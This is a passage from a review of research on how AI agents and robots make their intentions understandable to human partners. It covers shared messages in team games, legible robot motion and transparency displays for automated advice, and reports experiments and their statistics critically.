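In another set of games, two pairs of players worked on different parts of the order, each of which included heavy blocks. Teams did better when players shared intentions only with their partner and facts with everyone than when they did the reverse (p = 0.009). A player's plan to visit a room matters most to the teammate who might go there too, while a block's location may be useful to anyone.

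More messages sometimes made the larger teams slower, even though the software players had no trouble reading them. The players were programmed to look ahead to the next block in the order, so when they all learned where it was, several went to get it. Singh and colleagues believe a different look-ahead rule could reduce this problem. An experiment with software cannot show whether people would avoid the problem by guessing that someone closer will go, or make it worse by forgetting what a teammate said.

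### What human teams tell each other

People who play without software partners send many kinds of messages. Johnson and colleagues had 12 people play in teams of two to eight and let them talk freely. When the order of colours was simple, they mostly talked about where things were and who should do what. As the order became more complex, they shifted to progress updates, such as saying that someone had picked up a block. The researchers did not report whether the teams that talked this way were faster.

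Butchibabu and colleagues (2016) compared fast and slow teams in *Implicit Coordination Strategies for Effective Team Communication*. They placed boards between the players in 13 teams of four and asked them to stay silent, so all messages went through a menu in the game. Each team did an easy task with six blue blocks, a hard task with six blocks in a mixed order of five colours, and tasks of medium difficulty. Teams sent an average of 1.4 messages per block in the easy task and 3.4 in the hard one.

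In the hard task, the five fastest teams sent messages about which blocks came next more frequently than the five slowest (p = 0.039). Butchibabu and colleagues conclude that teams did better when members volunteered information about their next goal. In the easy task, the slowest teams sent more updates on other matters, such as which room the sender was in.

The evidence for this conclusion is thin. The p-value of 0.039 does not meet the stricter threshold of 0.017 that the researchers had set because they were making several comparisons. The cause could also run the other way, since a team that finds blocks quickly has more to say about them. And the researchers' category included many messages that do not announce an action, such as "Room A2 contains a yellow block", which counted if the team still needed a yellow block.

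The software studies drew the line elsewhere:

| Message | Experiments with heavy blue blocks | Singh and colleagues | Butchibabu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Room 4 holds a yellow block" | Fact | Fact | About the next goal |
| "I have picked up a yellow block" | Fact | Fact | About the next goal |
| "I have delivered a yellow block" | Goal | Intention | About the next goal |

All three groups of researchers classify the report of a delivery as a message about goals or intentions. Singh and colleagues reason that a player who has delivered a block has dropped one goal and may be about to adopt another. But the message describes something that has already happened and works like a status message. Some of the benefit the researchers attribute to intentions may therefore come from prompt reports of finished work. To find out, an experimenter could have some teams send only "I will fetch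 the yellow block" and others only "I have delivered the yellow block", and compare their times.

### Showing a cooking partner's plans

Players cannot see each other in Blocks World for Teams, but they can in Overcooked, a video game that researchers have adapted for experiments. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they carry ingredients to a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and try to serve as many dishes as possible before time runs out. Even though they can see each other, they may block each other's path, because two cooks cannot stand in the same square, or both fetch an onion when the pot needs only one.

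For *Trusting Artificial Agents* (2023), Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian recruited 60 people online to play 50 short games each with a software cook. Half saw the recipe the cook was working on and the actions it was about to take. The other half saw only the kitchen.

People who saw the software cook's intentions trusted it significantly more, believed that it contributed more to the team, and pressed fewer keys. Scores did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.37). Across participants, scores tended to be lower when the software cook contributed more, which suggests that it was not very good and that people would gain little by leaving more of the work to it.

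In *Communicating AI intentions to boost Human AI cooperation*, Berberian, Le Guillou and Pagliari report that experiment again along with two newer ones. In one of the newer experiments, 68 people could hand items to their partner, a software cook. Those who saw the cook's intentions devoted a larger share of their actions to handing over items and again trusted it more, but this time their scores were significantly lower. The researchers attribute this to the cook's poor performance. On this view, the display made people more cooperative, and cooperating more with a weak partner lowered their scores.

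The other new experiment, with 100 people, measured feelings of responsibility and control. In some games, only the person could reach certain ingredients, so the team could not succeed without their help. In these games, people who saw the partner's intentions felt more responsible for the outcome. People who saw intentions also judged their own control more accurately, feeling more in control when a game went well and less in control when the interaction went badly.

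In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the software cooks were neural networks that chose one move at a time and had no readable plan to announce. The researchers therefore trained a separate model to predict each cook's next three moves from its past behaviour. Drawing these predictions as arrows on the kitchen floor clearly improved scores.

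They divided 87 people into three groups. One group saw these predictions, one saw random arrows and one saw no arrows. Everyone played in five kitchens with two software cooks, one of which had learned to work with a greater variety of partners. The predictions raised scores in four of the five kitchens, and people who saw them felt better able to tell what their partner intended. Random arrows did not help, so the improvement did not come merely from having something extra on the screen.

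In the remaining kitchen, the predictions made no significant difference. One cook could easily fill the pots while the other served, and most teams worked this way, so their routes hardly crossed. This agrees with the calculation about announcements, because partners who rarely clash gain little from knowing each other's next move. The arrows did not noticeably lower scores either. Glancing at an arrow probably takes much less time than reading a sentence.

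The predictions were useful even though they were imperfect. In games with people, the model correctly predicted about 60% to 87% of individual moves, depending on the kitchen and the cook. It was usually less accurate with people than with software partners, probably because people's behavior varies more. Wang and colleagues warn that poor predictions could reduce trust, and that someone who tampered with the predictor could use it to mislead people.

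Several differences might explain why Wang and colleagues found higher scores and the French researchers did not. The arrows showed where the partner would step next, which a person needs to know to avoid blocking it, whereas a recipe helps more with dividing up the work. Wang and colleagues also ran the game at half the speed, which gave players more time to use what they saw. Their software cooks may also have been better partners. No experiment has varied these differences one at a time. An obvious next step would be to show the same arrows at both speeds, with a strong and a weak partner.

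### A robot's planned path

Arrows on a floor are easy to draw in a game, and a headset can do something similar for a real robot by overlaying its planned movement on the person's view of the room. For example, when an industrial arm is about to swing over a workbench, the person needs to know whether it will hit anything.

Rosen and colleagues asked 32 people to judge whether a robot arm's planned motion would cause a collision. Participants were faster and more accurate with a mixed-reality headset than with a desktop display, according to a summary in *ROS2MR* (2026), a paper on software for displaying robot motion. The headset probably helps because it shows the path at full size among the actual objects, whereas a person at a desktop has to relate a picture on a screen to the space around the robot.

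The experiment compared two ways of showing the plan, so it does not measure the benefit of seeing a plan over seeing none. Judging a path is also easier than doing one's own job next to the moving arm. Wang and colleagues mention an experiment closer to that situation, in which showing a person the robot's plan in a headset significantly improved how well the two worked together.

A displayed path shows exactly which space the arm will pass through, unlike a sentence such as "I will move to the left side of the bench". It gives less information about why the arm is going there or what it will do afterwards. The system that Rosen and colleagues tested also let users set a target position for the robot's hand, so they could use the display to direct the robot as well as to follow it. Displaying a path requires equipment that the person must wear or look at. Where that is impractical, a robot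 can move in a way that makes its goal clear.

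## Movement that shows its goal

A robot arm reaches for one of two cups that stand close together, and a person has to fetch the matching saucer. If the arm takes the shortest route, its path is much the same for either cup, so the person has to wait until it is nearly there. If it swings out to the right at the start, the person can guess that it is going for the right-hand cup and start fetching that saucer. Because the reach itself signals the goal, the person needs no headset or screen.

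The message works because people look for reasons behind what they see. They expect a moving agent to have a destination and to head there without wasting effort. A swing to the right would be a clumsy way to reach the left-hand cup but is only slightly inefficient for reaching the right-hand one.

### Predictable and legible motion

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can work it out quickly and confidently. A planner for predictable motion looks for the path that is most probable given the goal, P(path | goal), while a planner for legible motion looks for the path that makes the goal most probable, P(goal | path).

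Their experiments confirmed that the two properties can conflict. With the cups, the straight reach is more predictable and the swing is more legible. The conflict disappears when the possible goals are far apart, as when a robot in a corridor shows which end it is heading for by driving there.

"Predictable" has a narrower meaning here than in research on joint activity, where partners need to foresee each other's actions well enough to plan. Legible motion also helps with that kind of planning, since it gives a partner earlier notice of what the robot will do.

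### How the observer's belief changes

The model assumes that the observer expects efficient movement. Efficiency depends on a cost, which for reaching movements is half the squared speed, added up over the whole movement. A straight line at constant speed has the lowest cost. At any moment, the observer's belief in a goal G is proportional to

P(G) × exp(−[C + R(G) − D(G)])

Here P(G) is how likely the goal G seemed beforehand, C is the cost of the path so far, R(G) is the cost of the best remaining path to G, and D(G) is the cost of the best path to G from the start. The sum in square brackets is the extra cost of the robot's path if G were its goal. Each unit of extra cost divides that goal's weight by about 2.7. Dividing each weight by the total turns the weights into probabilities.

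Suppose that goals A and B are equally likely and each costs 10 to reach from the start. The robot is going to A.

| Partway through the movement | Direct path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Cost so far | 3 | 3.3 |
| Best remaining cost to A | 7 | 7.1 |
| Best remaining cost to B | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Extra cost if the goal is A | 0 | 0.4 |
| Extra cost if the goal is B | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Belief in A | 0.62 | 0.83 |
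| Total cost of reaching A | 10 | 10.4 |

On the direct path, the weights are exp(0) = 1 for A and exp(−0.5) = 0.61 for B, so the belief in A is 1 / 1.61 = 0.62. On the curved path, the weights are 0.67 and 0.14, which gives 0.83. The curved path is a less efficient way to reach either goal, but it reduces B's weight by a much larger proportion. It makes the robot's movement 4% less efficient.

The legibility score averages the belief in the true goal over the whole movement, with more weight on early moments, when the information is most useful. If the movement lasts T seconds, a common choice of weight at time t is T − t:

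legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) × (T − t) dt / ∫ (T − t) dt

For a four-second movement sampled after one, two and three seconds, the weights are 3, 2 and 1. If belief in A rises from 0.62 to 0.75 and then 0.95 on the direct path, the score is about 0.72. If it rises from 0.83 to 0.93 and then 0.99 on the curved path, the score is 0.89.

A practical weakness of the model is that only the remaining costs affect the belief. The cost so far is the same whichever goal the observer has in mind, so it cancels out. Suppose a wild detour has already cost 6.5, and reaching A would cost another 8 and reaching B another 11. The model gives a belief in A of 0.95, although the whole movement to A will cost 14.5. A real observer might well conclude that the arm was faulty.

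In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how far a robot's path could depart from what an observer would expect. In their studies with novice users, exaggerating the movement within that limit made the goal significantly easier to identify. Beyond the limit, the movement became confusing and people were significantly less confident that they knew the goal.

### Preparing tea with a robot

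In these early studies, people watched the robot but did not work with it. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015), 18 people prepared tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot fetched one of four coloured cups, while the person worked out which one it was reaching for and collected ingredients from bins of the same colour.

Each participant worked with legible, predictable and functional motion. Functional motion only has to reach the goal without hitting anything. Its planner joins randomly sampled arm positions, which can send the arm on strange detours. The researchers generated several functional paths and used the least legible, so their results for functional motion reflect a bad case rather than a typical one.

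They measured coordination time, from the robot's first movement until the person named the cup or reached for the right ingredients. When the possible cups stood close together, coordination time was 33% shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = 0.01), and 17 of the 18 people were faster. Coordination took significantly longer with functional motion than with either of the others. When the cups were far apart, legible motion had no advantage over predictable motion.

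People did not finish their part of the order significantly faster with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = 0.27). Some guessed the cup early but then hesitated and looked back at the robot to check. The robot also took longer over its part than people did over theirs, so a person's earlier start could do little to complete the order sooner.

People rated the teamwork as far more fluent with predictable or legible motion than with functional motion (p < 0.0001 for each). Legible motion scored slightly higher than predictable motion, but the difference was not significant. Twelve of the 18 participants preferred legible motion overall. The evidence for its advantage over predictable motion therefore comes from coordination time and participants' preferences.

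People also tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable, and some called the straight reach inefficient. The researchers suspected that people saw a motion as expected because it was easy to work with. They showed videos to 16 other people who did not have to guess the goal, and these people chose the predictable motion about 70% of the time as the better match for their expectations. A questionnaire about whether a robot moved "as expected" may therefore partly measure how easy the robot was to work with.

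### Passing in a hallway

Someone who meets a robot in a hallway can already see which end it is heading for but needs to know on which side it will pass. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) compared these two kinds of information in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*. Forty-five people walked back and forth along a two-metre-wide hallway while a robot came the other way.

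The researchers used the recorded movements to calculate the moment from which the two stayed on course to pass at a comfortable distance. The table shows how long before their closest point this moment came.

| What the robot's movement was designed to show | Time before the closest point |
|---|---|
| Its destination | 0.08 seconds |
| Nothing beyond avoiding a collision | 0.28 seconds |
| A passing side picked at random | 1.22 seconds |
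| A passing side adapted to the person (two versions) | 1.16 and 1.63 seconds |

The person and the robot approached each other at about 1.4 metres per second. At that speed, when the robot showed a randomly chosen side, it was clear which side they would pass on about 1.7 metres before the closest point, compared with 40 centimetres when the robot only avoided collisions. Showing the robot's destination was no better than showing nothing.

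The robot that picked a side at random is the most informative comparison. A robot that adapts to the person also gets out of the way, which would help even if the person learned nothing from its movement. A random choice is often the side the person would not have chosen, yet these encounters also resolved early. People walked more smoothly beside the random robot too. They rated it no more competent than the robot that signalled nothing, but gave the adaptive versions higher competence ratings.

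In a second study, 45 other people walked the same hallway while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. The two adaptive versions again settled the passing side earlier, at 1.78 and 2.35 seconds, against 0.81 for the robot that only avoided collisions. This time the ratings did not differ between the robots. Distracted people may respond to a robot's movement without forming much of an opinion about it, so designers who rely on questionnaires could miss the benefit.

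### Carrying an object together

Partners who carry something together feel each other's movements as well as seeing them. In *Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* (Yang and Mavrogiannis, 2025), 24 people each worked with a wheeled robot to carry a light stick past an obstacle, with one partner at each end. Both partners had the same destination, but they had to settle on passing to the left or the right without discussing it.

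The robot estimated how likely the pair was to pass the obstacle on each side, based on the stick's position and how both partners were moving. It then calculated the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest, at 1 bit, when the two sides are equally likely and falls to about 0.47 bits at 90:10. The robot chose movements that reduced this uncertainty while making progress and avoiding the obstacle. An early pull to one side made that side more likely, and the person could go along with it or pull the other way. Either side would work if the pair settled on one in time, whereas the robot in the tea experiment had a fixed goal to reveal.

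Each person made three trips with each of three versions of the robot, for 72 trips per version.

| How the robot chose its movements | Successful trips | Fluency rating (1 to 7) | Average time of successful trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing uncertainty about the side | 98.6% | 5.73 | 28.5 seconds |
| The same method without that aim | 88.9% | 4.64 | 28.9 seconds |
| Following paths learned from people | 51.4% | 3.67 | 25.0 seconds |

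The first two rows give the fairest comparison because those versions differed only in whether they were designed to reduce uncertainty. The version designed to do so failed on one of 72 trips, compared with eight for the other version. The learned paths were faster when they worked, but nearly half of the trips that used them failed.

Yang and Mavrogiannis attribute the improvement to pairs agreeing earlier on which side of the obstacle to pass. But the pairs also took wider paths around it, which lowers the risk of a collision even if the person learns nothing from the path. Also testing a robot that simply kept further from obstacles would separate the two effects.

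Several participants were unsure how to communicate with the robot or whether it was registering their signals. *Learning Human-Humanoid Coordination for Collaborative Object Carrying* (2025) addresses communication from the person to the robot. When a person pushes or pulls the load, the humanoid robot infers the intended movement from the force and continues it without further guidance. In that study, twenty-three people rated how readily the robot yielded and how well it matched their height.

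### Showing what the robot thinks the person wants

Some assistive robot arms share control with their user. The user steers with a joystick while the robot infers which object the user wants and helps move the arm towards it. If two objects lie in nearly the same direction, the help looks the same for both. The user can't tell whether the robot has inferred the right object, and so keeps steering to be safe.

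*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) exaggerated a robot's assisting movement so that it pointed more clearly to the object the robot had inferred as the goal, much as a listener repeats a phrase to check that they have understood it. In a simulation, 20 people paused halfway and said which of two objects the robot had inferred. They were right in 54% of trials with ordinary assistance, barely above chance, compared with 96% with moderate exaggeration and 99% with strong exaggeration.

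Fifteen people then used a real arm to reach for one of two boxes eight centimetres apart. With legible assistance, they used the controller 27% less, but the task took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. The tea experiment could not show this slowdown because every movement in it took the same amount of time.

People in the simulation found the stronger exaggeration more intuitive than the moderate version, but they rated the collaboration about the same, and some found the robot too assertive.

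Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. A clear movement towards the wrong box should help the user notice the mistake sooner, but the user might have more trouble correcting it. As the robot becomes more confident and gets closer to its inferred goal, the user's share of control falls from 60% to as little as 20%.

### Legible choices

The order in which someone does things can also reveal a goal. A person who collects every part of a cabinet's frame before assembling anything shows a partner that the frame comes first, so the partner can start on the drawers. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025) use this example in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, which applies legibility to decisions in teams. Their legible agent favours actions that would be likely for its own goal and unlikely for other possible goals.

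The tests used only software agents. In one task, a leader and a follower had to meet at six food items in an order that only the leader knew. The follower inferred the next item from the leader's actions. Teams with a legible leader finished significantly sooner on five of seven grid sizes. On the larger grids, the follower identified each item about 8 to 17 steps earlier on average.

The leader and follower then hunted seven prey. On a 10 × 10 grid, teams needed about 90 steps with a legible leader and 113 with a leader that took the most efficient actions. On larger grids the advantage disappeared. Faria and colleagues suggest that the effort a leader puts into signalling gives the prey more time to gather. The prey kept as far from the hunters as possible and did not try to read their plans, so the advantage probably disappeared because of the leader's detours, not because the prey worked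 out the plan.

The follower also inferred the leader's goal with Bayes' rule, which makes it close to the ideal observer for a legible leader. People may infer different goals from the same actions, so these results do not show how much a human teammate would benefit.

### When the observer has something else in mind

To plan a legible path, a robot's planner must know which goals the observer is considering. Suppose a third cup, C, stands on the outer side of the curve to A, and the planner has left it out. The best path from the start to C costs 10, the same as for A and B. Partway along the curve, the best remaining cost is 7.1 to A, 8.7 to B and 6.9 to C. The curve makes B unlikely, but an observer who considers all three cups now gives C a probability of 0.50 and A only 0.41, while the robot's model still puts the observer's belief in A at 0.83.

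The observer's position also matters. Someone at the side of the table may hardly see a sideways swing that is obvious to someone facing the robot. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, asked people to guess a robot's goal from partial movements and compared their guesses with the scores from ten legibility formulas. How easily people could read a movement depended on their viewing angle and how much of it they had seen.

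One remedy is to calculate legibility from the observer's viewpoint by projecting the path and the goals onto the plane the observer sees. *SLOT-V* (2022) proposes another remedy, which is to learn the model of the observer from data instead of writing it by hand.

A path that is clear to one observer may be ambiguous to another. Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, score a path separately for each observer, counting only the part that observer can see. Their planner can send a robot through a teammate's field of view so that the teammate learns its goal. It can also use nearly the same formula to raise an opponent's belief that the robot is heading for a decoy goal. They tested the planner in simulation, with stationary observers and no human participants.

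An observer learns nothing from a path they don't see, which limits how far the idea applies to software. An AI agent that has to fix a login fault could write a test for the login page before it changes any code, and a programmer watching the files would see what it was working on. A programmer in a meeting would miss this, but could later read a short announcement, which takes the agent very little effort to write. A legible order of work is more promising where the person watches the result take shape, as when an agent and an analyst edit the same spreadsheet. If the agent fills in the headings of a new table first, the analyst can see which columns are coming, and the agent does no extra work because the table needs headings anyway.

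## Explaining advice that a person can accept or reject

An operator has to send one of two uncrewed vehicles to search a stretch of coast. A planning program recommends vehicle 1, and the operator has 25 seconds to accept the advice or send vehicle 2 instead. The operator needs to know whether the advice is right. Announcing the program's next action would not help, because the program will do nothing until the operator decides.

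An operator who accepts every recommendation is right only as often as the program is. To do better, the operator has to reject wrong recommendations without rejecting too many right ones. Designers add explanations hoping to make this easier, and researchers have tested many of them on tasks like this one.

### Three levels of detail

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sorts what an interface can show about an automated partner into three levels, modelled on the three parts of situation awareness (perception, understanding and prediction). Level 1 covers the machine's current state, goal and proposed action. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers the outcome it expects, the chance of success and the uncertainty in the forecast.

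Suppose that arrival time counts for 80% of the choice between the two vehicles, while fuel use and the risk of detection count for 10% each. The recommendation might then look like this:

| Level | What the program shows | What the operator can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal and proposed action | "Send vehicle 1. Arrival time matters most." | Whether the program has the right goal |
| 2. Reasoning | "Vehicle 1 arrives sooner. Vehicle 2 uses less fuel and is harder to detect." | Which comparison decided the matter |
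| 3. Projected outcome | "Vehicle 1 needs 14 minutes plus 4 for rain, so 18. Vehicle 2 needs 23. Either figure could be 2 minutes out." | Whether the sum is right, and how close the choice is |

Now suppose the map also shows fog on vehicle 1's route, which will add 8 minutes. The program has overlooked it. Vehicle 1 will take 26 minutes, so vehicle 2 is the better choice. Nothing at level 1 or level 2 looks wrong. At level 3, the operator can compare the sum with the map and see that the sum leaves out the fog delay.

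Chen and colleagues do not expect every operator to go through all the levels in order. Someone short of time may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome. They also favour pictures over text. In one design they describe, a vehicle's icon is larger the sooner the vehicle can arrive, and its opacity depends on how well the vehicle's equipment suits the mission. The operator can then see at a glance why the program did not choose the closest vehicle.

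More information may not always raise an operator's trust in a program, since an operator who learns that the program is unreliable should trust it less.

Researchers usually count hits and correct rejections, but Chen and colleagues also list an outcome in which an operator rightly rejects the machine's plan and then replaces it with another bad one. Most of the experiments below rule this out by offering only two options, so anyone who rejects wrong advice automatically makes the right choice. With ten possible plans, an operator who spotted the error would still have to find a good alternative.

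### Experiments with uncrewed vehicles

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports an early test of the model in which people directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a program offered a first and a second choice of plan. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of detail, and in three of the eight, outside information such as the commander's intent made the program's advice wrong. With more detail, people performed better, trusted the program more and found it more usable, without taking longer or having a higher workload. According to the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems, US Army researchers found that people became better at accepting right plans and rejecting wrong ones.

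*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five experiments, including Mercado's. Showing people the machine's reasoning generally improved their performance, but some researchers found that people did worse when they received more information than that. In one experiment, information about reasoning and predicted outcomes improved situation awareness, but the improvement disappeared when the display also included uncertainty.

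A longer series at the University of Western Australia measured hits and correct rejections separately. Students chose between two vehicles by comparing arrival time, fuel use and risk of detection, which were weighted differently in each mission. The map showed four environmental factors, such as rain, but only those on a vehicle's route mattered. When the planning program gave wrong advice, it had overlooked a relevant factor or misjudged its effect. In some missions the program made a mistake too small to change the recommendation, so students could not simply reject the advice whenever they spotted an error.

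*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) compared a display of the program's final scores with one that also showed how it had calculated them. The 193 participants worked with a program whose plan and underlying figures were both correct in either 65% or 90% of missions. The fuller display cut the average time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds and lowered workload. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) tested a larger difference in detail. One display showed little more than how the program had weighted the three criteria, and the other added the scores and the calculation. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) repeated that comparison in two more experiments.

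| Experiment | How often the program was right | Hits with less and more detail | Correct rejections with less and more detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gegoff and colleagues, 2023 | 65% or 90% | 88% and 94% | No significant difference |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024, group without confidence labels | 75% | 85% and 91% | 72% and 73% |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025, first experiment | 80% | 88% and 92% | No significant difference |

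The hit rates in the first row are not quite comparable with the others, because Gegoff and colleagues counted a hit only if the person also judged correctly whether the program's figures were accurate. In all three rows, though, people accepted more of the right advice but caught no more of the wrong advice.

In 2025, Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of their team's experiments. On average, more detail led people to accept more of the right advice, but not to reject more of the wrong advice. It also sped up correct decisions, reduced workload, and made people trust the program more, find it more usable and be more inclined to agree with it. Pooling makes these averages more precise, but all six experiments used the same or a very similar task, and the two newest tested only students. In an earlier Australian experiment, people given more detail rejected less of the wrong advice and were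 worse at telling right advice from wrong.

### What the extra hits are worth

Suppose an operator handles 100 missions and the program is right in 80 of them. Given more detail, the operator accepts correct advice 95% of the time, up from 90%, and still rejects wrong advice 70% of the time.

| | Less detail | More detail |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, out of 80 | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong advice rejected, out of 20 | 14 | 14 |
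| Correct decisions | 86 | 90 |
| Wrong advice followed | 6 | 6 |

Mistakes fall from 14 to 10 because the operator rejects correct advice four fewer times. The operator still follows wrong advice as often as before.

The benefit of making fewer mistakes depends on how much harm each kind does. Suppose rejecting good advice wastes 1 unit of fuel and following bad advice loses 10. If a person rejects good advice 4 times instead of 8 but still follows bad advice 6 times, the number of mistakes falls by 29%, from 14 to 10, while the fuel lost falls by only 6%, from 68 units to 64.

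Researchers often summarise such results with two measures from signal detection theory. Sensitivity, written d′, describes how well a person tells right advice from wrong. The criterion, c, describes the tendency to agree, and a more negative value means a stronger tendency. If H is the proportion of right advice that the person accepts and F the proportion of wrong advice, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

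Here z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0. In the example, F stays at 0.30, sensitivity rises from 1.28 + 0.52 = 1.8 to 1.64 + 0.52 = 2.2, and the criterion moves from −0.38 to −0.56. The sensitivity values are close to those in the 2024 experiment, where sensitivity rose from 1.79 to 2.18 among people who saw no confidence labels.

The operator became better at judging advice but did not catch more errors. With the new sensitivity and the old tendency to agree, the operator would have accepted about 93% of the right advice and rejected 76% of the wrong advice, making about 89 correct decisions and following one fewer wrong recommendation. Instead, the operator in effect used all of the improvement to agree more often.

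### Why wrong advice still gets through

A likely reason is that the detailed display shows sums the operator would otherwise have to work out. This saves time when the advice is right, but when the advice is wrong, the sums contain the error. To find it, the operator has to compare the display with the map, and if the program left out the fog, the only clue is a missing symbol. This would explain faster decisions and more hits without more correct rejections.

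People may also stop checking a program that is nearly always right. In the 2023 experiment, participants with the fuller display rejected 76% of the wrong advice from the less reliable program but 65% from the more reliable one. The evidence for this difference is modest, since it was significant in a planned comparison but not in the overall analysis. Gegoff and colleagues suggest tracking people's eyes, or hiding parts of the display until people ask for them. Either method could distinguish participants who never looked at the calculation from those who looked and missed the error.

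Mercado's participants had two advantages. The program was wrong in three of the eight missions, which gave them good reason to stay alert. Its errors also came from lacking outside information, such as the commander's intent, so an operator who knew that information could see that it was missing from the program's reasoning. In the Australian task, the program had the same information as the operator but processed it badly, which is harder to spot.

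The effect of an explanation can depend on what else the operator knows. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied people who supervised a convoy of three vehicles while a program sometimes suggested a different route. When participants had information only about their current route, seeing the program's reasoning made them less complacent. Adding a further detail that was open to interpretation made them complacent again, and they performed worse. In a second experiment, participants also had information about the alternative route, and seeing the reasoning made little difference.

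### Choosing the detail and showing confidence

If people skim detail that is always shown, they might read it more carefully when they ask for it. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in 2025 by letting students choose between the two displays in each mission. The first experiment had 73 students and the second had 88.

Participants asked for the fuller display in only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it appeared at once and caused little clutter. In the second experiment, 21 people never asked for it and 12 always did. In the first, students rated the missions where they asked for it as harder, at an average of 5.5 out of 10 compared with 3.9 for the rest. They did not ask for it significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus.

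Giving people the choice did not make their decisions more accurate than giving everyone either display. In the first experiment, people with the choice also had a higher workload. The researchers could not fairly compare missions in which people asked for detail with the others, because people probably asked on harder missions. An experimenter could measure the effect of asking by granting only a random half of the requests.

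Another idea is to tell people when to be careful. In the 2024 experiment, 67 of the 131 participants saw a label saying that the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and they had learned in training that these meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right. The labels were accurate, as the program was right in 45 of the 50 "highly" confident missions in each block of 100 and in 30 of the 50 "somewhat" confident ones.

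| Label | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Somewhat confident | 87% | 74% |
| Highly confident | 91% | 64% |

So people used the labels, doubting the less confident advice more. They caught more errors but also rejected more good advice. These percentages amount to about 85 correct decisions per 100 missions, compared with 84 for people who saw no labels. The labels had no significant effect on any measure.

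Participants seem to have had little room to improve. Someone who accepted every highly confident recommendation would have got 45 out of 50 right, and participants got about 44. They could also have improved on the 20 wrong recommendations with the weaker label, but they already rejected about 15 of those. To do better, they needed a way to tell which of the 50 recommendations with the weaker label were wrong, and the label was the same on all of them.

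In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) also found no benefit from confidence estimates. Their participants steered a simulated ship away from collisions using a program that recommended which way to turn.

Pharmer and colleagues had more success with an explanation that people read once, before they started. In an earlier experiment, participants had followed the program's advice only 71% of the time, although it was right 87% of the time. They had learned a navigation rule that favours turning right to pass behind the other ship, and they accepted 89% of the recommendations to turn right but only 63% of those to turn left. The researchers then made the program take the navigation rules into account and told new participants that it did. People followed the advice more often and steered more safely. Since the program and the instructions changed together,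 the improvement may have come partly from advice that fitted the rule better. Even so, an explanation given in advance takes no reading time during the task, and it can address an objection that would otherwise recur.

### Information without a recommendation

The recommendation itself may discourage people from thinking, and a display could instead give them the scores and let them choose. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this with 142 students in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*. One group saw no added information, another saw the program's scores, and a third saw both the scores and the calculations. Every student completed one block of missions with recommendations and one without. The recommendations were right 82.5% of the time.

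Recommendations raised accuracy from 85% to 89% and sped up correct decisions by about a second. Without them, people were better at judging whether the program's figures were accurate, at 94% compared with 93%. This fits the idea that people read the figures more carefully without recommendations, but the difference is tiny.

The researchers had predicted that added information would help most when there was no recommendation. In their planned comparisons, it instead improved accuracy when a recommendation came with it and made no significant difference otherwise. But a significant result in only one of two conditions doesn't show that the effect differs between them. The direct test of that difference was not significant (p = 0.28), so the experiment doesn't settle whether explanations need a recommendation to be useful.

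A fuller explanation may be quicker to use than a partial one but still take longer than no explanation. People made correct decisions in 15.7 seconds when they saw the calculations, 19.9 seconds when they saw only the scores, and 14.2 seconds when they had no added information.

### What the reviews found

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for experiments published between 2000 and the start of 2021 that compared different amounts of transparency in safety-critical work. Of more than 1,500 papers, 17 met their criteria. About half concerned military tasks, and eight used the three-level model. When people responded to a machine's proposals or supervised its work, transparency generally improved situation awareness and performance without adding to workload. The results varied with the task and, as in the nuclear control-room experiments, with where the information appeared.

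Most participants were not experts in the work they were simulating. An experienced operator might know which figure to doubt, or might ignore the explanation, and results from students cannot show which. None of the 17 experiments tested the model based on observability, predictability and directability. Those three properties are a useful checklist for designers, but the review offers no evidence that a display built around them works better than one built around the three levels.

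Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, differ on whether transparency improves performance. According to Pharmer and colleagues, Sargent and colleagues found that transparency greatly improved accuracy, moderately improved speed and made people rely more on automation. Rajabiyazdi's meta-analysis did not find the same performance benefit.

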